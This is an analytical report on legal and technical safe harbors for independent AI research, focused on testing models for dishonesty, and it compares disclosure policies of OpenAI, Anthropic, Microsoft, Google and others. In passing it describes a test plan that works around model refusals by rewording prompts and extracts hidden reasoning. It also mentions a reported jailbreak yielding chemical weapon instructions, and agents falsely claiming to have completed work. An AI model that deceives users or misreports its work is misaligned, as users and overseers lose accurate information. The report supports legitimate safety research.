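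Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, their June 2024 memo to Congress, that over 350 people had signed the open letter. The signatories were researchers and advocates, so the letter did not bind any company. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), they asked for a legal safe harbor for research that follows established disclosure rules, and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access.

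The letter's signatories wrote that a legal safe harbor would "indemnify" good-faith research. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, but the proposal doesn't commit companies to paying researchers' legal bills. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version published at a machine learning conference that July, replaced "indemnifying" in the abstract with the more accurate "protecting". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorsed the idea and kept the older word.

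### The legal half

Longpre and colleagues drafted the commitments as text for a company to adopt, with US law in mind. A company that adopts the text promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the rules in its vulnerability disclosure policy. Covering threats matters because a lawyer's letter can be enough to stop a project. The company also makes four narrower promises.

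The company gives up any DMCA claim for circumventing the technical measures that protect the services covered by the policy. This matters to an honesty researcher mainly at step 4 of the test plan, which involves prompting a model to reveal hidden text or decrypting that text. A developer's claim under Section 1201 is less implausible there than at any other step.

The company also agrees to treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This clause is flawed because it refers to "your security research". The proposal is plainly meant to cover more, since it defines the scope as the AI system's behavior, including behavior that the usage policy disallows. But a company that copied the clause word for word could later argue that a test for lying was not security research. Changing the phrase to "model research", the term used in the next clause, would remove the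 problem.

That next clause waives any restriction in the terms of service or usage policy that would prohibit the research, "but only for the limited purpose of your model research under this policy". It helps honesty testing the most, because the test plan conflicts with contracts far more than with statutes. A researcher could work around refusals during the study but would remain bound by the usage policy in everything else. Training a lie detector on Claude's answers in order to study Claude would probably qualify, while selling the detector would not. The waiver would also help at universities. Several of the proposal's authors point out in a 2025 brief for Stanford HAI that some institutions review projects for legal problems before approving them, and that the terms may deter approval.

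Finally, if someone else sues the researcher, the developer will "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith. For example, a model might invent a damaging claim about a real firm, and the firm might sue the researcher for publishing the transcript. The developer's statement might help the researcher's defense, but it would not cover legal fees or stop the case.

A company can waive only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues state that the legal safe harbor covers civil but not criminal liability, and they recommend that governments provide guidance or protection for tests that might produce illegal content. Such content is mostly a concern with image and video generators. For a text-based honesty test, the CFAA is the more relevant criminal law, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access after the company had declared the access authorized.

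### The technical half

The promise about accounts is weaker, since the company commits only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. In a post for the Knight Institute, eight of the paper's coauthors clarify that penalties include rate limits as well as suspensions. The company also promises not to limit research because it may be against the company's interests, to run an access program with independent and timely review, to offer transparent appeals, and to reinstate researchers it has wrongly penalized.

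Longpre and colleagues would prefer that companies let trusted outsiders approve researchers. They suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government pilot that shares computing power and data with researchers, and using universities and nonprofits as partners. Each partner would have its own API keys, decide who could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already been an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. If a company refuses to share the decision, Longpre and colleagues ask it to at least publish its criteria, respond to applicants within a set time, and explain its decisions.

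An appendix sketches how pre-registration and appeals could work together. Before testing begins, the researchers file a form with their names, affiliations, API key, research focus and timeline, and the sensitive topics on which they expect to break the usage policy. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff look for a form. Without one, the company may suspend the account. With one, staff consider three things:

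- whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research institution;
- whether the violations match the registered topics and dates;
- whether there is evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a vulnerability without the required notice.

Even if the answers favor the researcher, a company that still has concerns may suspend the account and then give its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer from outside the company. The proposal calls for documented criteria and "a fair timeline (e.g. 30 days)".

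### What the researcher owes in return

In exchange, the researcher accepts the standard duties of a vulnerability disclosure policy: staying in scope, avoiding harm, reporting promptly and keeping the details confidential, usually for 90 days. Longpre and colleagues add that reports should go through the same platform as the pre-registration form, and that details must stay confidential as long as releasing them would break the law. If a flaw exposes other people's data, the researcher must stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies.

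The duty to report promptly is the hardest of these for an honesty researcher to judge. A security researcher can tell when an exploit works, but an honesty researcher may need hundreds of runs before the rate at which a model lies means much. A report sent after the first lie would give the developer only a single example.

### Who judges good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues say that removing such language is the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. With that language in place, a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection because the company disliked the results, and would find out only after doing the work.

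Under the proposal, a court could decide afterwards whether the researcher had followed the rules. The researcher would still have to pay to defend a case, but a written promise not to sue gives a company a strong reason not to bring one and gives a judge a simple ground for ending it early. The technical safe harbor leaves companies with more control than the legal one. A developer can suspend a pre-registered account that has passed all three checks, and the independent reviewer is only an ideal. If the company also decides the appeal, it again has sole discretion in practice.

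### A flagged study

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a commercial model playing a sales agent will lie to invented customers about a faulty heater. The student registers a 60-day study of "deception under commercial pressure" and names a supervisor. On day 35, at step 3 of the test plan, the student runs a script that rewords each request the model has refused. The developer's software flags the account for circumventing safeguards.

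An employee finds the form. The university is on the approved list and the dates fit, but the student never mentioned working around refusals, so the employee cannot tell whether the script is part of the study. The company suspends the account and sends its reasons to the supervisor. The student appeals, and an outside reviewer compares the flagged prompts with the study's protocol. The reviewer finds that the prompts involve only heaters and fictional customers, and asks the head of department to confirm that the university supports the work. The company restores the account on day 65.

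This is much better than Midjourney's treatment of Reid Southen, who got no explanation. But the student's account reopened five days after the study's registered end date, with 25 days of testing left. Unless the reviewer also extends the dates, the remaining runs will fail the timing check the next time the software flags them. The proposal, as sketched, does not keep an account open during an appeal. The student could have reduced the risk by listing "attempts to get past refusals" on the form.

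Pre-registration carries another risk for honesty research in particular, because the developer learns from the form which API key belongs to people checking whether its model lies. The developer could treat that key differently, even unintentionally, such as by exempting it from a filter that applies to ordinary users. The results would then not reflect how the model behaves for those users. To prevent this, an outside body could hold the forms and release one only after an account is flagged. Researchers could also check for different treatment by repeating a sample of harmless prompts from an unregistered account and comparing the answers.

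### Malicious users and trade secrets

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection merely by claiming to be researchers. The protection depends on conduct, as it does in software security, so a company could still sue a fraudster. This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because a court has time to examine what happened. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts, because a company has to decide within hours whether to keep serving someone who may be dangerous. Pre-registration is meant to solve that problem, and a company could expose most impostors by calling the department they claim to work in.

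Klyman and colleagues go too far in their memo when they argue that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A published method can help people who would not have found it alone. The 2024 paper is more cautious and concedes that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Honesty tests are less dangerous than most red teaming, because a false claim about a heater, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon.

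The proposal addresses trade secrets less fully. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between admitting more researchers and ensuring that they all keep sensitive material confidential, but leave it to future work. Most of the test plan reveals no secrets other than the fact that the model lies. Step 4 also involves the model's hidden reasoning, which developers regard as valuable in itself. A company might let a researcher compare the reasoning with the answer and publish how often they conflict, but not the text of the reasoning. The proposal does not specify arrangements like this, and a developer could reasonably refuse to waive its ban on extraction until someone does.

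### Who pays, and who gets in

Reviewing applications takes staff, and Longpre and colleagues suspected that companies were already backlogged and had assigned few people to the task. They propose passing much of the work to universities and nonprofits, which they expect to help in exchange for wider access. But these partners would then need staff to do the reviews, and they would also be responsible for misuse of their keys. A university lawyer might therefore approve only the mildest projects, which would recreate the chilling effect inside the university.

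Outside review is also meant to reduce favoritism. The proposal reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programs, while applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. This evidence is informal, but a company has little reason to admit its harshest critics.

The technical safe harbor would favor researchers at accepted institutions. The paper recommends that these include major universities around the world and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, and it warns that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude critical ones. Even a broad list would leave out freelance journalists and artists. Southen is listed among the paper's authors without an institution, so he would probably have failed the first of the three checks, although his suspensions are the paper's main example of the problem. The legal safe harbor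 avoids this exclusion because it protects anyone who follows the rules. The technical safe harbor could include unaffiliated researchers by letting them register with a sponsor, such as a newspaper or a professional association.

### Publishing jailbreaks

The hardest objection is that a published method for getting a model to lie after it has refused may also get it to help with something dangerous. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would wait the usual 90 days before publishing, which works only if someone receives the report and acts on it.

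Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this assumption often fails. Both have found serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A 90-day period is of little use if the company does nothing during it.

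To report certain dangerous jailbreaks through a company's bounty program, other researchers have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that can keep them silent indefinitely, even after the company fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people post their findings on X instead, where criminals can copy them before the company responds. As evidence of the danger, they cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking.

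The 2024 proposal includes a limited embargo. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. An independent clearinghouse would eventually receive reports, grade them and coordinate publication, much as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software since 1988.

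This distinction suits honesty research well. A researcher can publish at once that a model lied in 30% of runs under pressure, describe the kinds of pressure, and withhold only the exact wording that defeated a safeguard. This tells readers what they need to know about the model while revealing very little to attackers. Other laboratories would have to request the withheld prompts to repeat the test, which is a modest drawback.

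A common severity scale would show which prompts need to be withheld. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale and is taking comments until December 21, 2026, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware. The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on four measures, and gives the most weight to how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. It covers only cyberattacks. On a similar scale for other harms, a prompt that only made a model lie about a heater would score close to zero, so the case for keeping it secret would be weak.

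### Nothing to patch

The 2024 duties give little guidance on what to do when the flaw is the model's general tendency to mislead. Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google's argument is stronger for dishonesty, because a filter can look for a known attack but usually can't detect when an agent falsely reports that it finished its work.

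Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a better starting point. Transluce, which investigated o3's false claims about its own actions, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it to cause near-term harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. It gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities. It classes most of what it studies, including behavior that makes a system less trustworthy, as "behavioral flaws" instead. An agent's overstating its progress would be a behavioral flaw, since no attacker is involved and there may be no specific fix.

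In a December 2023 statement that Longpre and colleagues quote with apparent approval, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued instead that the norm of giving companies time to act before publication should eventually extend to "AI misalignment disclosures". A model that deceives its users is a standard example of misalignment, so researchers who found one would again be expected to wait before publishing.

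In a hypothetical case where an agent writes 100,000 reports a day and 5% of them falsely claim a complete review, users would receive 450,000 false reports during a 90-day wait, with no warning to check them. The wait might be justified if it kept attackers from learning how to do harm, but here it mostly protects the company's reputation. A week or two of notice is easier to justify, because the developer may spot a mistake in the test, such as a setting that changed the model's behavior. A longer delay makes sense if publication would teach people how to make a shop's chatbot act against its customers.

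It can also be unclear whom to notify. If a shop uses its system prompt to instruct a model to hide a defect, a report sent only to the shop reaches just the party responsible. The model's developer can act against the shop or train the model to refuse such instructions, and customers need to know about the defect before they buy.

### Standard flaw reports

In March 2025 Longpre and 33 other authors, several of them from the 2024 group, published a follow-up called "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". The authors had ties to 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize its proposals: a standard report form, legal protection and rewards for people who report flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass on reports.

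The form would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, it would also include figures showing how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A report with these figures suits dishonesty much better than a bug report does. An honesty researcher could submit a lie rate for each scenario, with the number of runs and the number missing. The time of the test matters because developers can change a hosted model without telling users, and the result may then be impossible to reproduce.

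If a researcher sends a developer every prompt, the company could train the model on those examples. A retest could then show improvement while the model still lied in situations the researcher had not reported. Holding some prompts back, as Ren and colleagues did with a third of MASK, would guard against this.

The center would largely settle whom to notify, because it would send each report to everyone able to act on it, including the model's developer, the companies that build products on the model and, where appropriate, government agencies. It would also help when several companies' models had the same flaw. But the public would still find out last, after a delay. The center could set the delay for sensitive flaws, so it could presumably choose a short one for dishonesty, though the proposal does not guarantee this.

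The 2025 version of the legal promise is also more favorable to researchers. It says a company should refrain from legal action "if there is no evidence" that the researcher broke its rules, whereas the 2024 version required researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court. The change would make it harder for a company to sue on a bare assertion of bad faith.

Some of this now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and that the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. They then built a free tool, FLARE-AI, which requires six fields and accepts any kind of flaw. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A researcher reporting a laboratory finding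 that an agent overstates its work would answer no to all three, and the tool would presumably class the finding as a hazard, a condition that may lead to harm later.

When the tool launched in July 2026, it could deliver hazard reports to only a few organizations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University reports that one partner, the CERT Coordination Center, plans to issue the same public identifiers and notices for AI flaws that it uses for software vulnerabilities. The center issues those notices to warn vendors and users about known defects in a product. It could also use them to warn about a model's dishonesty, but it would have to accept the rate at which a model lies as a defect, and the system for software vulnerabilities has little precedent for flaws that appear in only some runs.

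FLARE-AI also gives no legal protection to the people who use it. Its creators write that safe harbors "remain essential". A researcher who files a report under their own name may be telling the developer which of its terms they broke.

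## What developers promised, company by company

Among eight large developers, only OpenAI has a safe harbor that explicitly covers research into how its models behave. It protects researchers from legal claims but not from losing their accounts. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have promised not to sue over security research, which usually does not include testing models for lying. Google and Cohere instead allow some research in their usage policies. xAI and Mistral have made no known promises that would help an honesty researcher.

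### The survey of early 2024

In their March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. No company earned full marks for a safe harbor, which required protecting research into a model's flaws in general, not only its security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere earned partial marks, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney earned none. Several of the researchers later wrote in their brief for Stanford HAI that no company offered "comprehensive protections".

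OpenAI came closest. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. For instance, a journalist might not count as academic, and OpenAI could argue that a sales agent's lie about a heater was unrelated to safety. They emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy exempted research and received no reply.

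Cohere had no safe harbor as such. Its usage policy allowed intentional stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API, provided that researchers immediately reported any output that broke the policy and used that output only to document the attack. Cohere did not promise not to sue, but a researcher who does what a contract permits has not breached it. The wording suited steps 2 and 3 of the test plan well, but step 5 less well, because training a lie detector on prohibited outputs goes beyond documenting the attack.

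Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved the right to decide whether the researcher had acted in good faith. Meta's promise covered privacy and security problems in its Llama 2 model, such as leaks of training data. Longpre and colleagues warned that Meta could use its discretion to revoke a researcher's right to use even a downloaded model.

The paper's main text lists Google among companies with bug bounties "and even safe harbors", but its table does not credit Google with a safe harbor. The table is probably more reliable because it applies a stated criterion to each company.

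### OpenAI's safe harbor and its testing ban

OpenAI now spreads its rules over several pages. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, covers security and sends readers to the company's bounty page for detailed rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, hosts that page. In a version of the page online in November 2025, OpenAI promises "Safe Harbor protection" for vulnerability research and, in a separate sentence, for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy".

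OpenAI uses "model issues" to mean problems with the content of a model's responses. Its examples include jailbreaks, hallucinations and "[g]etting the model to say bad things to you". Lying is not on the list, but a false statement to a customer is plainly a problem with the content of a response. The wording is also broader in one respect than the version Longpre and colleagues read. The phrase "academic research related to model safety" now appears in a sentence about possible rewards, while the protection applies to research on model issues by anyone, including freelance journalists.

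The same page is confusing about scope. OpenAI tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope, but describes issues with prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope". This probably means that OpenAI won't pay bounties for these reports and wants them sent through a separate form, but will still protect the people who do the research. Otherwise, its promise about model issues research would protect nothing.

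OpenAI's usage policy is harder to reconcile with the safe harbor, because since October 2025 it has forbidden "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. A researcher has two arguments that the safe harbor overrides the policy.

The first argument depends on the word "unsolicited". OpenAI tells researchers on its bounty page that they are "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy". It is hard to call testing unsolicited when the company has published an authorization and a form for the results, so on this reading the two documents do not conflict. But the argument doesn't help with the ban on circumventing safeguards, which has no similar qualification, and step 3 of the test plan depends on getting past refusals.

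The researcher needs the second, stronger argument to overcome that ban. OpenAI requires researchers to follow the bounty policy and any other relevant agreements, but adds, "In case of inconsistency, this policy takes precedence." This clause directly ranks the safe harbor above the usage policy for research that follows the bounty rules.

OpenAI could reply that the newer rule should govern, since it repeated the ban in November 2026, a year after that version of the bounty page. This reply is fairly weak, because the ban took effect on October 29, 2025, and OpenAI still had the safe harbor online the next month, so it evidently did not think the ban canceled the safe harbor. Courts are also reluctant to let a general rule implicitly override a specific promise. The safe harbor therefore seems to prevail, at least against a legal claim. A cautious researcher would still save a dated copy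 of the bounty page before starting, since OpenAI can revise it.

The protection's conditions were written for security bugs. Researchers must keep "vulnerability details" confidential until OpenAI's security team authorizes their release. The team aims to authorize release within 90 days but does not promise to. If OpenAI treated a model's rate of lying as a vulnerability detail, it could delay a paper indefinitely. The researcher could respond that OpenAI itself excludes model safety issues from its bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

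Another condition forbids access to confidential OpenAI data, which probably includes hidden reasoning. But when OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it invited reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. A researcher who comes across hidden reasoning by accident can stop and report it, but one who deliberately collects hundreds of examples for step 4 would probably lose the safe harbor. The announcement contains no promise of legal protection, so it does not settle whether the safe harbor covers collecting hidden reasoning.

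OpenAI has made no comparable promise to keep a researcher's account open or restore it. On the bounty page, it commits to protecting researchers, working with them to validate reports, fixing confirmed vulnerabilities and giving credit. If its software suspended the student in the heater study, the student could cite the safe harbor in an appeal, but OpenAI could refuse to reopen the account without breaking a promise.

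### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (February 14, 2025), still posted in 2026, expressly excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of responses. The heater study falls under both exclusions. In May 2026 Anthropic moved its vulnerability reports to a public bounty program on HackerOne. The program's May 7 terms again exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

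The argument that being out of scope affects only payment works at OpenAI but is much weaker at Anthropic, because Anthropic has not added a separate promise for research on models. Its safe harbor applies to people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities", and it uses "vulnerabilities" to mean flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its usage policy also forbids bypassing guardrails without prior authorization, which the bounty terms do not give. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) does authorize some attacks on its models, but only by accepted applicants looking for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

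Anthropic promises not to pursue any legal action over security research if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. This is the kind of wording Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to remove. Anthropic softens it by saying it will generally presume good faith if researchers keep to its guidelines. This gives careful researchers some reassurance, but Anthropic can still decide that they did not act in good faith.

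A large company can offer safe harbor without making itself the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. IBM (2025) does this in its policy of February 20, 2025, where it sets out what good-faith security research requires and promises not to pursue legal action against people who comply. It also waives any of its terms that conflict with the policy. IBM still decides how long a researcher must wait before publishing. The policy also excludes "non-technical vulnerability testing", so it would not protect an honesty study.

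Anthropic's guidelines would need changes to work for honesty research even if they covered model behavior. They bar researchers from downloading or retaining the data they collect, but an honesty study consists largely of saved transcripts. They also bar researchers from exploiting a flaw further than is needed to show that it exists. One lie is enough to show that Claude can lie, but measuring how often it lies takes hundreds of runs. Finally, they require that the sole purpose of testing be to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, which could be a problem for researchers who also want to publish a paper.

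Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety concerns. It says it supports researchers' right to publish, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Someone who notices a lie in ordinary use can report it safely, but Anthropic does not promise to overlook the breach if that person had to work around a refusal to produce the lie.

### Microsoft

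Microsoft was not in the 2024 survey, but its legal wording is now the most detailed of the eight. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, Microsoft promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of the bounty rules. It treats research that follows the rules as authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and state computer crime law. It also waives DMCA claims for circumventing protections on the covered applications and, for the research only, any conflicting restrictions in its site policies.

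Microsoft promises researchers more protection against third parties than Longpre and colleagues proposed. They asked companies to speak up for a researcher sued by someone else. Microsoft says it will do that, and that it will not share the substance of a report with an affected third party until that party agrees in writing not to take legal action over it. However, Microsoft will not pay for the researcher's defense, and it cannot authorize anyone to test another company's systems.

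These protections apply to security research. Microsoft pays no bounties for "content-related issues" with AI systems, although researchers can report them through the same portal as "AI derived harm". A false answer from its Copilot assistant would probably be one of these issues. A researcher could argue that Microsoft would not accept these reports if it considered the research unauthorized, but the safe harbor covers only conduct consistent with a program whose stated purpose is to find "significant technical vulnerabilities".

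Microsoft also reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. Anthropic doesn't tell researchers what will influence its decision, but Microsoft calls contacting the company beforehand "a significant factor". An honesty researcher therefore has good reason to describe the planned study to Microsoft and ask whether the safe harbor applies. Written confirmation would be far more useful than an argument about the general wording.

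Even when a developer allows this testing, academics might have to delay publishing their results. Microsoft requires bounty submissions to stay confidential until it has fixed the problem, and bars researchers from including them in "paper reviews or conference submissions" before then. A model's general tendency to mislead may never be fixed the way a software bug is, so a researcher who submitted such a finding could have difficulty publishing it.

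In 2026, during a dispute over flaws released by someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse, Microsoft said it would not pursue security researchers, The Record reported. The company said it was committed to good faith "regardless of past interactions". This may reassure people who look for security holes, but it does not change the position of researchers who test AI models for dishonesty.

### Google, Meta, xAI, Cohere and Mistral

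Google's most useful provision for honesty research is an exception in its generative AI usage policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The exception allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in Google's products as well as through its bounty program, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a company post from about a year after Google opened the program to AI flaws in 2023.

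An honesty study has a scientific purpose, so the exception gives the researcher a reasonable answer if accused of breaking the usage policy with the prompts. It helps less with restrictions in other documents, such as the ban on extracting models in the API terms. It is also not a promise to refrain from suing or to keep an account open. In the same post, Google describes its norms of working with researchers in good faith as "unchanged", but a researcher would struggle to enforce them in court.

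TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google's earlier bounty rules did not count misinformation generated in a user's private session as a vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the separate AI program Google set up in October 2025 excluded jailbreaks and "alignment issues". That would rule out bounties for reports of deception by a model. Google still encourages people to report such problems, so it seems to object only to paying for them.

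The scope of Meta's bounty programs appears to have changed little since early 2024. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025), which compares seven developers, describes the programs as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. Longpre and colleagues found nearly the same scope in early 2024. A study of whether a Meta model lies would fall outside it. This gap matters more for Meta's hosted assistant than for the models that researchers can download.

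xAI, now called SpaceXAI, separates the two kinds of report without promising protection for either. In a security notice on its website with an expiry date of June 7, 2026, xAI asks people to send jailbreaks and other model safety issues to one email address and security bugs to its bounty program on HackerOne. The notice warns bounty hunters that they participate at their own risk, and contains no commitment to refrain from legal action. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, so xAI's program may include it, but that safe harbor covers only security research.

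Cohere's permission for stress testing was the best fit for an honesty study in early 2024 and would probably have covered one. A researcher should confirm that Cohere's usage policy still contains it. The 2024 survey did not include Mistral, the French developer, and there is no sign of a public safe harbor for research on its models' behavior. An honesty researcher should ask Mistral for written permission before attempting steps 3 to 5 on its hosted service.

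### The eight developers compared

In the table, "none found" means there is no known public commitment on that point. The last column assumes a study like the heater study, with invented customers, repeated attempts after refusals, and no extraction of hidden reasoning.

| Developer and date of wording | Covers model behavior? | Gives up legal claims? | Protects accounts? | Who judges good faith? | Would an honesty study be covered? |
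|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nov. 2025 | Yes, as "model issues research" | Yes, if the researcher follows the bounty rules | No | The rules do not make OpenAI the sole judge | Probably, against legal claims only |
| Anthropic, Feb. 2025 and May 2026 | No | For security research | No | Anthropic alone | No |
| Google, about 2024 and Oct. 2025 | Partly, through a scientific exception in the usage policy | None found | None found | Not stated | Partly; the exception may excuse the prompts |
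| Meta, early 2024 and July 2025 | No | For privacy and security research | None found | Meta alone, in 2024 | No |
| Microsoft, Nov. 2026 | No | For security research, including CFAA and DMCA claims | No | Microsoft alone | Probably not, unless Microsoft agrees first |
| xAI, notice valid to June 2026 | No | None found | None found | Not stated | No |
| Cohere, early 2024 | Yes, as permitted stress testing | No, but permitted testing is not a breach | None found | Not stated | Probably, under the 2024 wording |
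| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | None found | No known protection |

The promises in the accounts column protect researchers the least. None of the eight developers is known to have adopted the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

### HackerOne's standard text

A developer that wanted to cover honesty research could use HackerOne's standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, released on January 20, 2026. In its announcement, HackerOne (2026) said that legal ambiguity could slow responsible testing. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

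HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith use of an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

This definition suits honesty research much better than the Justice Department's. A lie to a customer is a potential flaw even if nobody has broken into anything, and a paper that warns users about it promotes their safety. HackerOne also dropped the word "solely", which appears in the definition for its older security text, so a researcher who also hopes for a publication or a doctorate is not obviously excluded. A developer could still dispute a case where a business had used the system prompt to tell the model to lie. The word "potential" helps the researcher in that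 case, because the study might be needed to find out whether the behavior is a flaw.

A company that adopts the text makes three commitments. It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system. If someone else takes legal action, it will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the relevant information.

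These are close to the commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, but HackerOne's statement makes an important improvement by referring to "Good Faith AI Research" throughout, while the 2024 draft's clause on the CFAA mentioned only "security research". The statement also gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, including demanding payment for findings and copying a system to build a competing product. A lie detector built to study the model would not compete with it, so step 5 should be acceptable.

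The protection applies to research reported to the company while its program is active, so someone who publishes without reporting, or whose study outlasts the program, may not be covered. It also binds only the company that adopts it, and only for systems that company owns or controls. If a shop adopts the text for a sales chatbot built on a GPT model, OpenAI can still sue the researcher even though the shop can't.

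The text provides most of the legal safe harbor but very little of the technical one, because it does not mention account suspensions. Software often makes the first decision to suspend an account, and the company has not promised to review that decision, let alone within a set time. A researcher could therefore lose access for breaking a rule from which the company has exempted the research, although the researcher could argue that the exemption leaves the company no reason to suspend the account.

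HackerOne's guidance for companies says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, that the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree, and that the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. This is what Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the guidance describes these principles in terms of security research, and the statement that a company adopts does not repeat them. In a dispute, a researcher would have to persuade a court to read the statement in light of the guidance.

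The guidance also says that adopting the text "does not change the program scopes", so a developer could display HackerOne's badge for AI research and still list model responses as out of scope. Researchers need to check the program's scope as well as the badge.

There is no public sign that any of the eight developers has adopted the text. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. In its record of Anthropic's bounty terms from May 2026, the AI safe harbor field is empty. That is weaker evidence than a refusal, but Anthropic's exclusion of model behavior from the program also suggests that it has not adopted the text. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment at launch, and neither had responded by publication.

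Part of the reason may be how companies opt in. HackerOne enables its security safe harbor automatically for new programs, while a company has to select the AI version in its settings. OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so it could copy the wording into its own policy but would not get the badge.

### What the 2024 campaign changed

OpenAI's extension of its safe harbor to research on models is the only change by a developer that can be traced directly to the 2024 proposal. The source for that link is Longpre and colleagues, who had an interest in showing that their proposal worked. The timing supports their account, since OpenAI made the change in late January 2024, after seeing the draft and before the public letter appeared in March.

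The campaign also influenced HackerOne's text. HackerOne says its AI safe harbor aligns with recommendations including the June 2024 memo to Congress and the 2025 paper on flaw reporting. Several of the same researchers wrote both. But HackerOne had also pressed the government for clearer rules on AI research, so it might well have produced something similar without them.

Developers later made other changes for separate reasons. Anthropic expanded its bounty for jailbreaks in the summer of 2024, and HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* connects the expansion to voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House. Google shaped its October 2025 program around feedback from existing bounty participants, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI presented its 2026 Safety Bug Bounty as an addition to its security program and did not mention the letter. These programs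 gave researchers more places to report certain findings, but none added a promise not to sue over honesty tests.

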